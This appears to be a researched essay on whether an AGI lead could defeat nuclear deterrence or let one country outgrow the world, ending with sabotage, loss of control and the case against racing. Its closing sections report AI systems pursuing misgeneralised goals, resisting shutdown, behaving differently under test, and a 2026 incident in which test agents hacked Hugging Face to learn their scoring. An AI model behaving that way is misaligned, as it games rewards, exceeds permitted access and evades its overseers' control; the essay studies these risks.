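A secure second strike deters attack because the victim could still do unacceptable damage in return. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), mutual assured destruction exists when each side recognises that both have this ability.

The political scientist James Fearon explains how nuclear weapons affect the balance of power in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research organisation RAND. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy another country's cities without first defeating its army, not because of the size of the explosion. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make an invasion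 too dangerous to attempt. America's thousands of extra warheads do not change that.

Fearon compares a conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. With nuclear weapons, the conflict is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. By this reasoning, AI-driven economic growth would not let a country seize territory from a nuclear-armed rival, however much richer it became.

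States protect their second strike by hiding their weapons, hardening them and spreading them out. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described these methods in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The United States has missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Submarines are generally the hardest to find, because the search area is tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and the submarines are so quiet that two of them sometimes collide underwater.

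Lalwani and Winter-Levy explain that to defeat a nuclear deterrent, an attacker would have to destroy every weapon at once in a "splendid first strike", cut off the order to retaliate, or shoot down whatever the other side launched.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably give a state several ways to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. He expects better sensors to locate mobile launchers and even the quietest of today's submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into enemy territory, find the nuclear forces and sabotage them. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. He thinks the winner of the race could destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties".

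Situational Awareness cites Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel, in which the defenders stopped "99%" of 300 missiles, as evidence that missile defence can work. More than half of the 300 were actually slow drones. Even at that rate, three missiles out of 300 would get through, which is a very good result against conventional warheads but would be catastrophic if the warheads were nuclear.

### How reliable a disarming strike has to be

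Suppose the defender has 200 warheads and the attacker destroys each one independently with probability p. On average, 200 × (1 − p) warheads survive, and the chance that none survives is p^200.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average survivors out of 200 | Chance that none of 200 survives | Chance that none of 1,000 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 13% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% | 37% |
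| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% | 90% |

To have a 99% chance of complete success against 200 warheads, the attacker could miss only one warhead in 20,000. Missile defence makes this easier. If the strike destroys 99% of the warheads and missile defence stops 90% of the rest, each warhead has a one in a thousand chance of getting through, which moves the attacker from the first row of the table to the second.

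*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a formula for when such a strike would pay. Let π be the probability that it disarms the enemy completely, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of the attempt. The strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is small enough to ignore, a 13% chance of success justifies an attack only if the prize is worth about six and a half times the damage from retaliation. At 82% the prize must be worth a little over a fifth of the damage, and at 98% a fiftieth. An attacker would therefore need to know which row of the table applied. The formula assumes the same damage however many warheads survive, so it makes an attack look more worthwhile than it is when most of them survive.

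The paper contrasts this standoff with the race to AGI, in which it says the loser would have no second strike because the winner would dominate every domain. This assumes that AGI could disarm a nuclear power, which is an open question.

The table also relies on the strong assumption that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. If all 200 were on one submarine and the attacker had a 99% chance of sinking it, an average of two would still survive, but the chance that none survived would be 99% instead of 13%. There would be a 1% chance that the attacker faced all 200. Concentrated forces are therefore easier to eliminate completely than the table suggests.

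The assumption also leaves out failures that would affect many weapons together. A decoy that fools the attacker's software in one place will probably fool it elsewhere, and a defender that sees the missiles coming may launch everything in its silos before they arrive. If an attacker trusts its figure of 99.9% per warhead but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that such a failure will ruin the whole plan, its chance of complete success is about 65%. More accurate missiles could not raise that above 80%.

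### RAND's "wonder weapons" and Fearon's reply

Concern about a sudden disarming capability has reached the US Senate. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a subcommittee on cybersecurity, presented an analysis that Jim Mitre had written at RAND with his colleague Joel Predd. They warn that AGI might:

1. give the first mover a significant advantage through decisive "wonder weapons" that emerge suddenly;
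2. cause a systemic shift in the global balance of power;
3. enable people without expertise to develop weapons of mass destruction;
4. lead to artificial entities with their own agency that threaten global security;
5. increase strategic instability.

Mitre asked senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. His example suggests a weapon made of software, which would need no new factories. He was describing a contingency to prepare for, and claimed only that AGI "might" produce "a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025).

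Fearon addresses the list and argues that neither wonder weapons nor a shift in the balance of power is likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack. He is more worried about terrorists with biological weapons, and he takes no position on AI with its own agency.

Fearon first objects to how people argue about the subject, which he calls "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. People who can assume that AGI has any power physics allows can defeat every defence on paper. For example, if AGI could hack a country's nuclear command system, the country could disconnect the system from outside networks. If someone then supposes that the AGI could brainwash the officers in charge, Fearon admits that he has no answer, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems by then.

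The assumption that AI could confer godlike powers would not justify racing either. Fearon writes that the only rational course would then be to destroy all work on AI at once, since nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. He finds it more useful to ask what a superintelligence could not do.

Randomness is one limit on what an AI can predict. If a general chooses a plan of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the choice before the order goes out, because it lacks the information needed to predict the toss. Random choices could also make the paths of hypersonic missiles unpredictable. They protect a mobile launcher less, because an attacker that can watch the launcher continuously doesn't need to predict where it will go next.

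Missing information is a more serious obstacle for an attacker. An attacker cannot rehearse a disarming strike against the real target, the way engineers can run an air-traffic system and correct its faults. It would have to rely on simulations that make assumptions about hidden forces, and then thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right at the first attempt. Fearon cannot see how AGI could reliably estimate the probability of success. In terms of the table, an attacker might have a 99.9% weapon and be unable to tell it from a 99% one. Lalwani similarly asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

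### Sensor fusion, smuggled bombs and slow organisations

To find hidden weapons, an attacker has to combine readings from many sensors into a single picture, a task called sensor fusion. Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that the sensor fusion needed for a splendid first strike may be beyond any computer, even a quantum one. According to Fearon, the argument rests on results in theoretical computer science and on the defender's ability to make the problem harder with decoys.

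This kind of problem grows quickly. In a simplified example where two sensors each detect the same 20 objects, there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to match their readings, and adding a third sensor squares that number. Efficient methods can find the best match for two sensors without trying every possibility, but no one knows an efficient method that always works for three or more.

Results like this concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and software often finds very good answers to problems that are intractable in theory. Such answers would win most battles, but they may not be enough for a strike in which missing even one warhead could be disastrous, against an opponent who is trying to make the problem as hard as possible. AI would help that opponent too. The Modern War Institute essay suggests underwater drones that imitate the signature of a missile submarine, and fake imagery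 inserted into an enemy's satellite feed.

Even a perfect missile shield would not stop every nuclear weapon, because states can deliver them without missiles. Fearon suggests that if smugglers can bring huge quantities of drugs into a country, they could also bring in small nuclear devices, and he notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences. Even if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the nuclear powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces could not reach them. Fearon concedes that efforts to restore deterrence could bring new dangers.

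The last limit Fearon describes is on the leader's own organisations. AGI might produce a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories and work out how the armed forces would use it. They would have to make thousands of decisions, with conflicting interests and private information. Fearon compares this constraint to the impossibility of travelling faster than light and cites theorems about collective choice in support. The comparison is too strong, because organisations slow such changes down, sometimes by years, but do not make them impossible. Arrow's theorem, for example, shows that no method of combining individual preferences can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, but an army can field a new weapon without such a method.

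### Replies from the other side

Aschenbrenner can use robots to answer the point about organisations. If machines built the factories and then the weapons, far fewer people would have to agree or learn new jobs, and the leader could build enough weapons to overwhelm decoys and hiding places. This would take years even in his account, in which robot factories multiply and the leader's economy pulls away "within at most a decade".

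Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. The relevant measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side must spend to neutralise an extra weapon with what the other side spends to buy it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the missile's cost stayed the same, the advantage would shift to the defender.

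The leader could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would look for submarines' surface wakes, and satellites with lasers would look for submarines down to 200 metres. Underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike. Pimpale also thinks that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which would reduce the deaths from such a strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo against it.

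Pimpale's figures do not go far enough to support this. He suggests that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, but his example requires a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. Even that looks difficult, judging by the accounts of the two launch companies he uses as evidence. Research, development and administration make up about 50 to 70% of their spending, so if AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from manufacturing, materials and components. He gives reasons to expect some savings there, but robots would probably have to provide many of them.

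Arguing from speed is a better reply to Fearon than arguing from cost. The defender's countermeasures also need factories, trained people and thousands of decisions, and the defender would have to manage this with worse AI. It does start with a working arsenal, and only a few of its weapons need to survive. But deterrence might fail for a time if the leader's sensors improved faster than the defender could build decoys. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus". A partial precedent is that the United States was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, as Winter-Levy noted. To exploit this, it would also have had to destroy the Soviet Union's other nuclear weapons at the same moment.

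But today's lead of four to seven months would probably be too short for Pimpale's projects. The United States does not plan to launch even the first satellite of its own radar constellation until 2028. A leader with so little time would need a method that worked with existing equipment.

Hacking is the obvious candidate for such a method. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, accept that it might work against the systems that transmit launch orders, but point out that the weapons themselves are not networked and can run on 1950s technology. Fearon adds that a hack would disable an enemy's command system only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. The hack would thus be the first stage of a conventional or nuclear attack, and the attacker would still have to find the submarines.

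Superintelligence might also produce capabilities that nobody has thought of. Aschenbrenner gives "remotely deactivating all the nukes" as an example of what new science might permit. Fearon discounts superintelligence because we cannot currently conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues object that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. Speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them.

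This is a fair objection to anyone who treats Fearon's limits as proof that deterrence will survive. But it leaves open how likely an unknown weapon is, and whether it would arrive before a rival had something similar. There is also no reason to assume that a machine so far beyond human understanding would stay under its owner's control. The gorilla comparison is therefore a better reason to fear superintelligence than to expect the country that builds it to win.

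### If deterrence holds, and if it breaks

Goldstein and Salib argue in Lawfare that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AGI threatens to break deterrence, they argue, everyone is in danger regardless of who wins, because states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

They describe what those risks might be. A government that feared the assassination of its leaders by drones could give more people the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or build a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. A weaker state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by blowing up a hidden nuclear stockpile where it is stored, which no missile defence could stop. All of these would make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely.

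Some plans for a nuclear response to an attack on a country's leadership or command system already exist. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system that passes launch authority down the chain of command if an attack cuts off the leadership. The Modern War Institute essay also quotes a 2022 North Korean statement that if hostile forces endangered its command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately".

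The dilemma is a stronger argument against wanting a race than against the claim that the race is decisive. Goldstein and Salib write that a country with the only working nuclear arsenal could demand tribute from other nations or annex large parts of the world. A government that expected deterrence to fail could agree with everything they say about the danger and still conclude that it had to win the race. Its rivals could conclude that they had to attack or sabotage its AI programme before it succeeded.

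AI might also undermine some countries' nuclear deterrents but not others. For example, it might undermine Britain's, which depends on a few submarines, but leave Russia's mixture of submarines, silos and trucks intact. Even a state that can still launch a second strike can protect only what it would plausibly risk nuclear war for. America's arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country with AGI could win proxy wars much more easily, so if the United States lost the race, it would lose "the power to police the globe" but could still defend its own territory.

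Hendrycks and colleagues call this sort of superiority "subnuclear dominance" and distinguish it from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance. Cyberweapons that could wreck a country's infrastructure, or a new generation of drones, might be enough. Fearon accepts that AI could have such effects in conventional war. If China were the first to use AI for better targeting, for example, it might be able to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that once several countries had the technology it would favour defenders, because attacking troops have to expose themselves to advance, but that would not help a country attacked before it had caught up.

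Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Against countries without them, the leader could have something close to the coalition's superiority over Iraq, unless a nuclear-armed ally was willing to risk its own cities to defend them. A large enough lead could therefore let a state coerce much of the world, though it would still have to bargain with its nuclear rivals.

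## Economic growth as a route to dominance

A country whose economy grew much faster than the others' for long enough could in principle come to dominate them without building a new weapon, attacking anyone or breaking a treaty. If it produced nine-tenths of the world's output, it could outspend all its rivals combined on research, armed forces and foreign aid.

### How long outgrowing the world would take

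The United States produces about a quarter of world output, or one dollar for every three that other countries produce. To reach 90%, it would have to produce nine dollars for every one of theirs, a 27-fold gain relative to them. If the leader grows at a yearly rate g and everyone else at r, the number of years this takes is

ln 27 / ln((1 + g) / (1 + r))

If the other countries grow at 3% a year, a leader that starts with 25% of world output needs this long:

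| Leader's annual growth | Years to 50% of world output | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 50 | 87 |
| 30% | 5 | 14 | 24 |
| 100% | 1.7 | 5 | 9 |

China grew at nearly 10% a year for about three decades after 1978, but it started poor and could adopt technology that richer countries already had. No large economy has sustained 30% annual growth, a common threshold for "explosive" growth. Fourteen years at that rate would make the leader's economy about 39 times as large. Other countries growing at 3% a year would increase their output by half over the same period, but they would matter much less because their share of the world economy would shrink.

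The table assumes that the leader's growth takes off while everyone else carries on at 3% for years.

### Why the largest economy might pull away

Tom Davidson examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative. He wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He considers only the economics and leaves out the chance that other countries would intervene by force.

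Davidson argues that AI and robots could create a feedback loop in economic growth. Today a country cannot quickly turn money into more workers. Once AI and robots could do both mental and physical work, a country could spend its output on more of them, which would produce more output to spend. Davidson expects growth to keep accelerating as a result, though he acknowledges that most economists expect no large acceleration from AGI.

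In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose two economies that do not trade produce 60% and 40% of world output. If the larger one starts out growing at 30% a year, the smaller one starts at 20%. In a little over three years, the larger economy grows 16-fold and the smaller 2.7-fold, which gives the larger 90% of the total. If their growth rates stayed at 30% and 20%, reaching that share would take roughly 20 years.

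If the United States stopped trading with the rest of the world while it had 25% of world output, the other countries could trade among themselves as an economy three times its size, and they would outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can cut itself off without falling behind. Davidson finds it plausible that the United States would reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. This holds if American output rises eightfold relative to everyone else's, from a ratio of 1:3 to 8:3.

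The comparison with Britain is generous, since the economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that Britain's share of world output only about tripled between 1700 and 1870. If American output tripled relative to the rest of the world's, the United States would produce only half of the total. A bloc would start from a stronger position, because the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

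No country makes everything it needs, however. Without trade, the United States would have to reproduce the work of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half of what remained, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would soon recover. But the leader might lose more than other countries, because its growth would depend most on chips, and the companies that supply them are spread across several countries.

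Members of an alliance would also have to worry about being shut out by their own allies. If countries with 51% of world output could shut out the other 49%, members with just over half of the alliance's output could later do the same to the rest. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country would not face this problem because its government could stop any part from breaking away.

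### What happens when technology spreads

Davidson himself finds fairly convincing the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. This objection challenges the basis of his model. If a country doubles its workers and machines, it doubles its output, but that alone does not make it grow faster. A larger economy grows faster mainly because it does more research. Its discoveries would also speed up growth in competitors that copied them, so the leader's size is an advantage only to the extent that it can keep its discoveries from them.

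Suppose that everyone else grows at 3% until they have copied the technology and then grows as fast as the leader. The leader's share of world output rises during the delay and then stops rising. Starting from 25%, it ends up here:

| Delay before the others catch on | Leader grows at 30% | Leader grows at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 26% | 29% |
| 7 months | 28% | 33% |
| 2 years | 35% | 56% |
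| 5 years | 52% | 90% |

The United States now leads in developing the technology by four to seven months. In that time, even an economy that doubled every year would raise its share of world output by only a few percentage points. A two-year lead at that rate would take it past half of world output, the point from which Davidson argues the larger economy can pull away without help. Economic dominance therefore requires a lead of years in using the technology, so a lead of months in developing it would have to grow several times over.

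The United States would find it hard to keep the technology at home. Davidson notes that OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of the results. Anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American companies would compete to sell AI services to foreign businesses. An AI system might teach German workers to build robots with the machines they already have, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany.

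To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid its own companies from making very profitable sales, making the country poorer in order to make other countries poorer still. Davidson suggests two ways this could happen. A small group might seize power, use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy, and block any trade that helped competitors. Or a bloc led by the United States might extend the existing controls on chip exports until authoritarian countries had no access to AGI. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort of this kind.

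A commenter under the LessWrong version of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects secrecy to become easier once AI systems do the research, because no human employee will have secrets to leak and no human spy will be able to join the team. The commenter thinks that even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and the others did not attack it or cut off its trade. The lack of human researchers is a good reason to expect less espionage against laboratories. But others could still copy products, and a small nation that kept its robots at home would have to do without other countries' factories and raw materials.

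Investment abroad could give the leading country a large share of the world's income without a matching share of its production. If American companies owned half of the capital in other countries, and 80% of income there went to owners of capital because machines did most of the work, Americans would receive 40% of foreign income. That would be 30% of the world's income, and the 25% of world output produced at home would bring their total to 55%. Foreign governments could tax or seize the factories on their soil, however, so this income is a weaker basis for domination than it sounds.

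### RAND's model of runaway growth

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models two competing blocs to find out when a lead widens and when it fades. He tracks the leader's advantage in technology, x, and in deployment, z, which is how widely its economy uses AI. Without the limits of hardware and the initial head start, they change as follows:

dx/dt = ax + bz

dz/dt = cx + dz

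Here b is how much wider use improves the technology, and c is how much better technology widens its use. If a and d are negative, each advantage would fade without the other as the follower caught up. The gap can still widen if b × c is greater than a × d. For example, if each advantage would fade at 20% a year, a × d is 0.04, so values of b and c slightly above 0.2 would be enough. A leader could therefore pull away without an intelligence explosion, because using AI widely would teach it how to make AI better. A shortage of chips and data centres can interrupt this loop, though a richer country can afford to build more of both.

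Nobody has measured b or c for AGI, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of between three months and two years. In about half of the runs, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income after 20 years. In another fifth or so, the two blocs were converging, and this share hardly depended on the length of the head start. In the remaining runs, the gap was widening slowly, and the leader was on average about 30% richer.

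These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range from which Sytsma drew a, −0.3 to 0.5. In about five out of eight runs, a was positive and the technology gap fed its own growth, which is how his model represents an intelligence explosion. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs, or about 5%, produced one. Even with an intelligence explosion, the gap took about ten years on average to reach that size.

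In Sytsma's model, a widening gap is much harder to stop if an intelligence explosion causes it. In some runs he imposed strict controls on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure once it was five times as rich as the follower. The strongest controls prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 12% of cases with one. He assumes that AI can replace all human labour and stays under control, and he leaves out trade in goods and the alliances that other countries might form. He also says that such an economic advantage is not the power to coerce.

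### Ding's case against the importance of being first

An invention makes a country richer by spreading within it, so this spread has a different effect from spread between countries. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have become powerful more by spreading technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which are useful in almost every industry.

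Ding's most recent historical case is Japan. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, recalls that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would become the leading economic power because it dominated consumer electronics and semiconductors, but this never happened. According to another review, the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, Ding's explanation is that the United States used computers more effectively across its economy, helped by a larger supply of software engineers and computer scientists.

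He finds the same pattern in two earlier industrial revolutions. Britain's strength lay more in its mechanics, who could build and maintain iron machinery for many trades, than in its famous cotton industry. In the late nineteenth century the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and standardised parts through its factories, even though Germany had the better chemical industry.

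Ding therefore judges a country's prospects by its "skill infrastructure", the education and training that produce large numbers of competent engineers. For AI, he gives more weight to how many universities can train such engineers than to what a few elite laboratories achieve. On this measure, he considers the United States better placed than China.

Three cases cannot settle the matter, and each has other explanations. Japan, for example, had about half as many people as the United States, so it would have needed about twice the American output per person to overtake the US economy. The cases also concern which country becomes the leading power, and none of the winners came close to dominating the world economy. Britain produced about 9% of world output at its height, and the United States produced a little over a quarter after the Second World War.

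Writers who agree with Ding that adoption matters can still disagree about who is ahead. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that China is probably winning the contest to put AI to use. It cites more than 100 million daily users of ByteDance's Doubao chatbot, over 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, and China's 54% share of the industrial robots installed worldwide. The robots are the best of this evidence, since downloads don't show whether anyone's work improved, but many factory robots do repetitive jobs that need no advanced AI. In the letter that the Lowy Institute quotes, Dan Wang says the United States should build more power stations, revive manufacturing and get companies and workers to use AI, because otherwise China might do better once computing power is no longer the main constraint.

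### Whether AI could do the adopting

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, give a more general reason to expect slow growth in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that people and organisations can change only so fast, however quickly AI improves. When factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, they gained little until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work, which took decades. In fields such as medicine, an AI system must be reliable as well as capable before anyone should depend on it.

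Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey that found about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. Use has grown since then, but the figures still show that many people can try a technology without relying on it much. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of change, even 10% annual economic growth would be a surprise, and no country would outgrow the rest of the world for generations.

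AGI might break this pattern because, unlike earlier general-purpose technologies, it could do the work of adoption itself. Aschenbrenner expects a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that joins a company much as a new employee would, using the same software and reading the same documents. It could also make up for the shortage of engineers that matters so much in Ding's account, since a company could run as many copies as it had chips for.

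This would make adoption much faster, but some delays would remain. Hospital managers would still have to decide whether to let AI prescribe drugs, and a power station would still need permits and time to build. Faster adoption also wouldn't favour the leader over other countries. The same system could reorganise companies in India or Germany as soon as they could rent it, or they could download an equivalent a few months later. Growth would rise everywhere, and the leader would pull away only if it denied the system to others.

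### What the extra output would buy

A larger economy still has to be turned into power over other countries. Jacob Stokes studies this step in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. He argues that reaching AGI first would not automatically bring international supremacy. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) lists the five ways in which he thinks AGI could shift power between Washington and Beijing:

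1. faster growth and greater productive capacity;
2. more influence over the global information environment;
3. new military capabilities;
4. the risk of losing control of AI systems;
5. wider political consequences.

A country could gain in some of these ways and lose in others. For example, the automation behind 30% growth could put much of the population out of work and leave the government too busy with unrest at home to press its advantage abroad. The Cipher Brief article calls the coming workforce upheaval a blind spot in American strategy.

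Rapid growth could greatly increase a country's military power. After 14 years of 30% annual growth, a country that spent 3% of its output on defence would be spending more each year than its whole economy had produced at the start. It could afford projects that now look far too expensive, such as putting tens of thousands of missile interceptors in orbit. But a nuclear-armed rival would have years to hide more weapons, find allies or attack before it fell too far behind.

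An economic lead might also be temporary, because other countries could catch up once the leader's technology approached physical limits. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would have an enormous and permanent advantage. But it is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources. If it could not, claiming them could only make permanent a dominance that the country already had.

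A company might also try to outgrow the world. Davidson imagines one that monopolises advanced AI and acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots. Everyone else owns roughly $400 trillion of physical capital, so the company would have to double its own every month to overtake them within nine months, before competitors caught up. He originally expected a doubling to take about a year, but later thought faster growth more plausible after an intelligence explosion in software. He considers the scenario unlikely, partly because a government would have strong reasons to step in.

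A winner with a lead of months and open trade would get a first-mover advantage and perhaps enough extra wealth for winning to matter greatly. Dominance would take about 5 to 14 years of growth at 30 to 100% a year, and the leader would have to keep the technology from competitors throughout. Even then, it would have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense only if its wealth also enabled it to overcome nuclear deterrence. Growth would therefore be a much slower route to power than a disarming cyberattack. Governments would have years to notice what was happening, and the leader would need its own government's help to keep the technology from competitors for that long.

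## Sabotage, loss of control and the case against racing

Even if superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, a country that raced for it might come second, provoke an attack, or build a system it could not control. Any of these could leave it worse off than if nobody had raced, so the size of the potential gain is not enough to justify racing.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the assumptions behind the case for racing to argue against it. They grant that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and that states know this and put their own survival first. They argue that anyone who believes all this should expect a race to cause war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy.

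The danger of war comes from the side that is losing the race. If Chinese leaders believe that an American project will make their nuclear deterrent useless, they have a strong reason to stop it before it succeeds, because by assumption nothing will deter its owner afterwards. They might launch cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, betting that the United States would not risk its own cities by escalating.

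Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the runners-up regularly turned to military force. Players risk nothing by attacking, so this is weak evidence of how governments would act. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report a similar tendency in exercises at RAND. Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which the US government could have carried out only by bypassing its usual procedures.

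A state could race without much risk of war if its rivals had not noticed what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing, which would remove the main reason to race against them. It could try to hide its project, but rivals can watch its data centres, power use, supply chains and researchers. Rivals might also hold off from attacking because they expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time to spare for safety. Espionage creates a further dilemma, because the leader's lead shrinks if rivals can steal its work, but preventing theft gives them more reason to attack.

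A decisive advantage requires a system to pull ahead of every other military and every other AI very quickly. That speed makes loss of control more likely because it leaves engineers less time to adapt their methods of control. A system able to defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's. If the system stayed under control, whoever commanded it would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners, so the United States could lose its democracy even after winning the race.

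The weakest step is the claim that nobody needs to race against an unaware rival. American officials might expect China to become aware of the stakes in two years and want to finish first. They might also fear that a Chinese company would build AGI without its government having planned it. Either would be a reason to race now, while sabotage is least likely. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, and they think this reduces the risk of preventive war. But they also think a state would be most willing to risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, so the safer period could end just as the project began to succeed.

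The trap argument also applies only to those who think the prize is decisive. Someone who expects AI to make a country stronger, but not able to dominate the others, can still favour competing hard. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general lead in technology.

### If nobody can control the system

A state wins the race only if its superintelligence does what the state wants. If developers cannot ensure this, it matters little whose laboratory finishes first.

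Rendall and colleagues explain why control might fail. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour they like, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, and some would lead to very different behaviour afterwards. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. It could therefore harm people without being hostile to them, as the builders of a dam might flood an anthill. Testing may not reveal the problem, because frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour.

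Current systems provide some evidence of this. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, one of the investigators, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. The incident shows that capable systems will break rules to get a reward. It does not show that control is impossible, since OpenAI's staff could still trace what the agents had done, but they would not have that advantage over a superintelligence.

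Experts disagree about how likely such a failure is. In the 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043, though an AI can seek power without being able to take it.

A state might race even if it took the risk of losing control seriously. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build. On the same figures, an agreement would only have to reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10% for holding back to be the better choice.

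A state's willingness to risk losing control of AI depends heavily on whether its officials see defeat as no better than extinction. When the physicist Arthur Compton considered the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Officials responsible for national survival may rank the outcomes differently, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that such officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

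### Whether a lead buys safety

Advocates of racing can cite the risk of losing control as a reason to race. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of it for extra safety work. If somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, it is better for a careful developer to get there months ahead than for two developers to arrive together.

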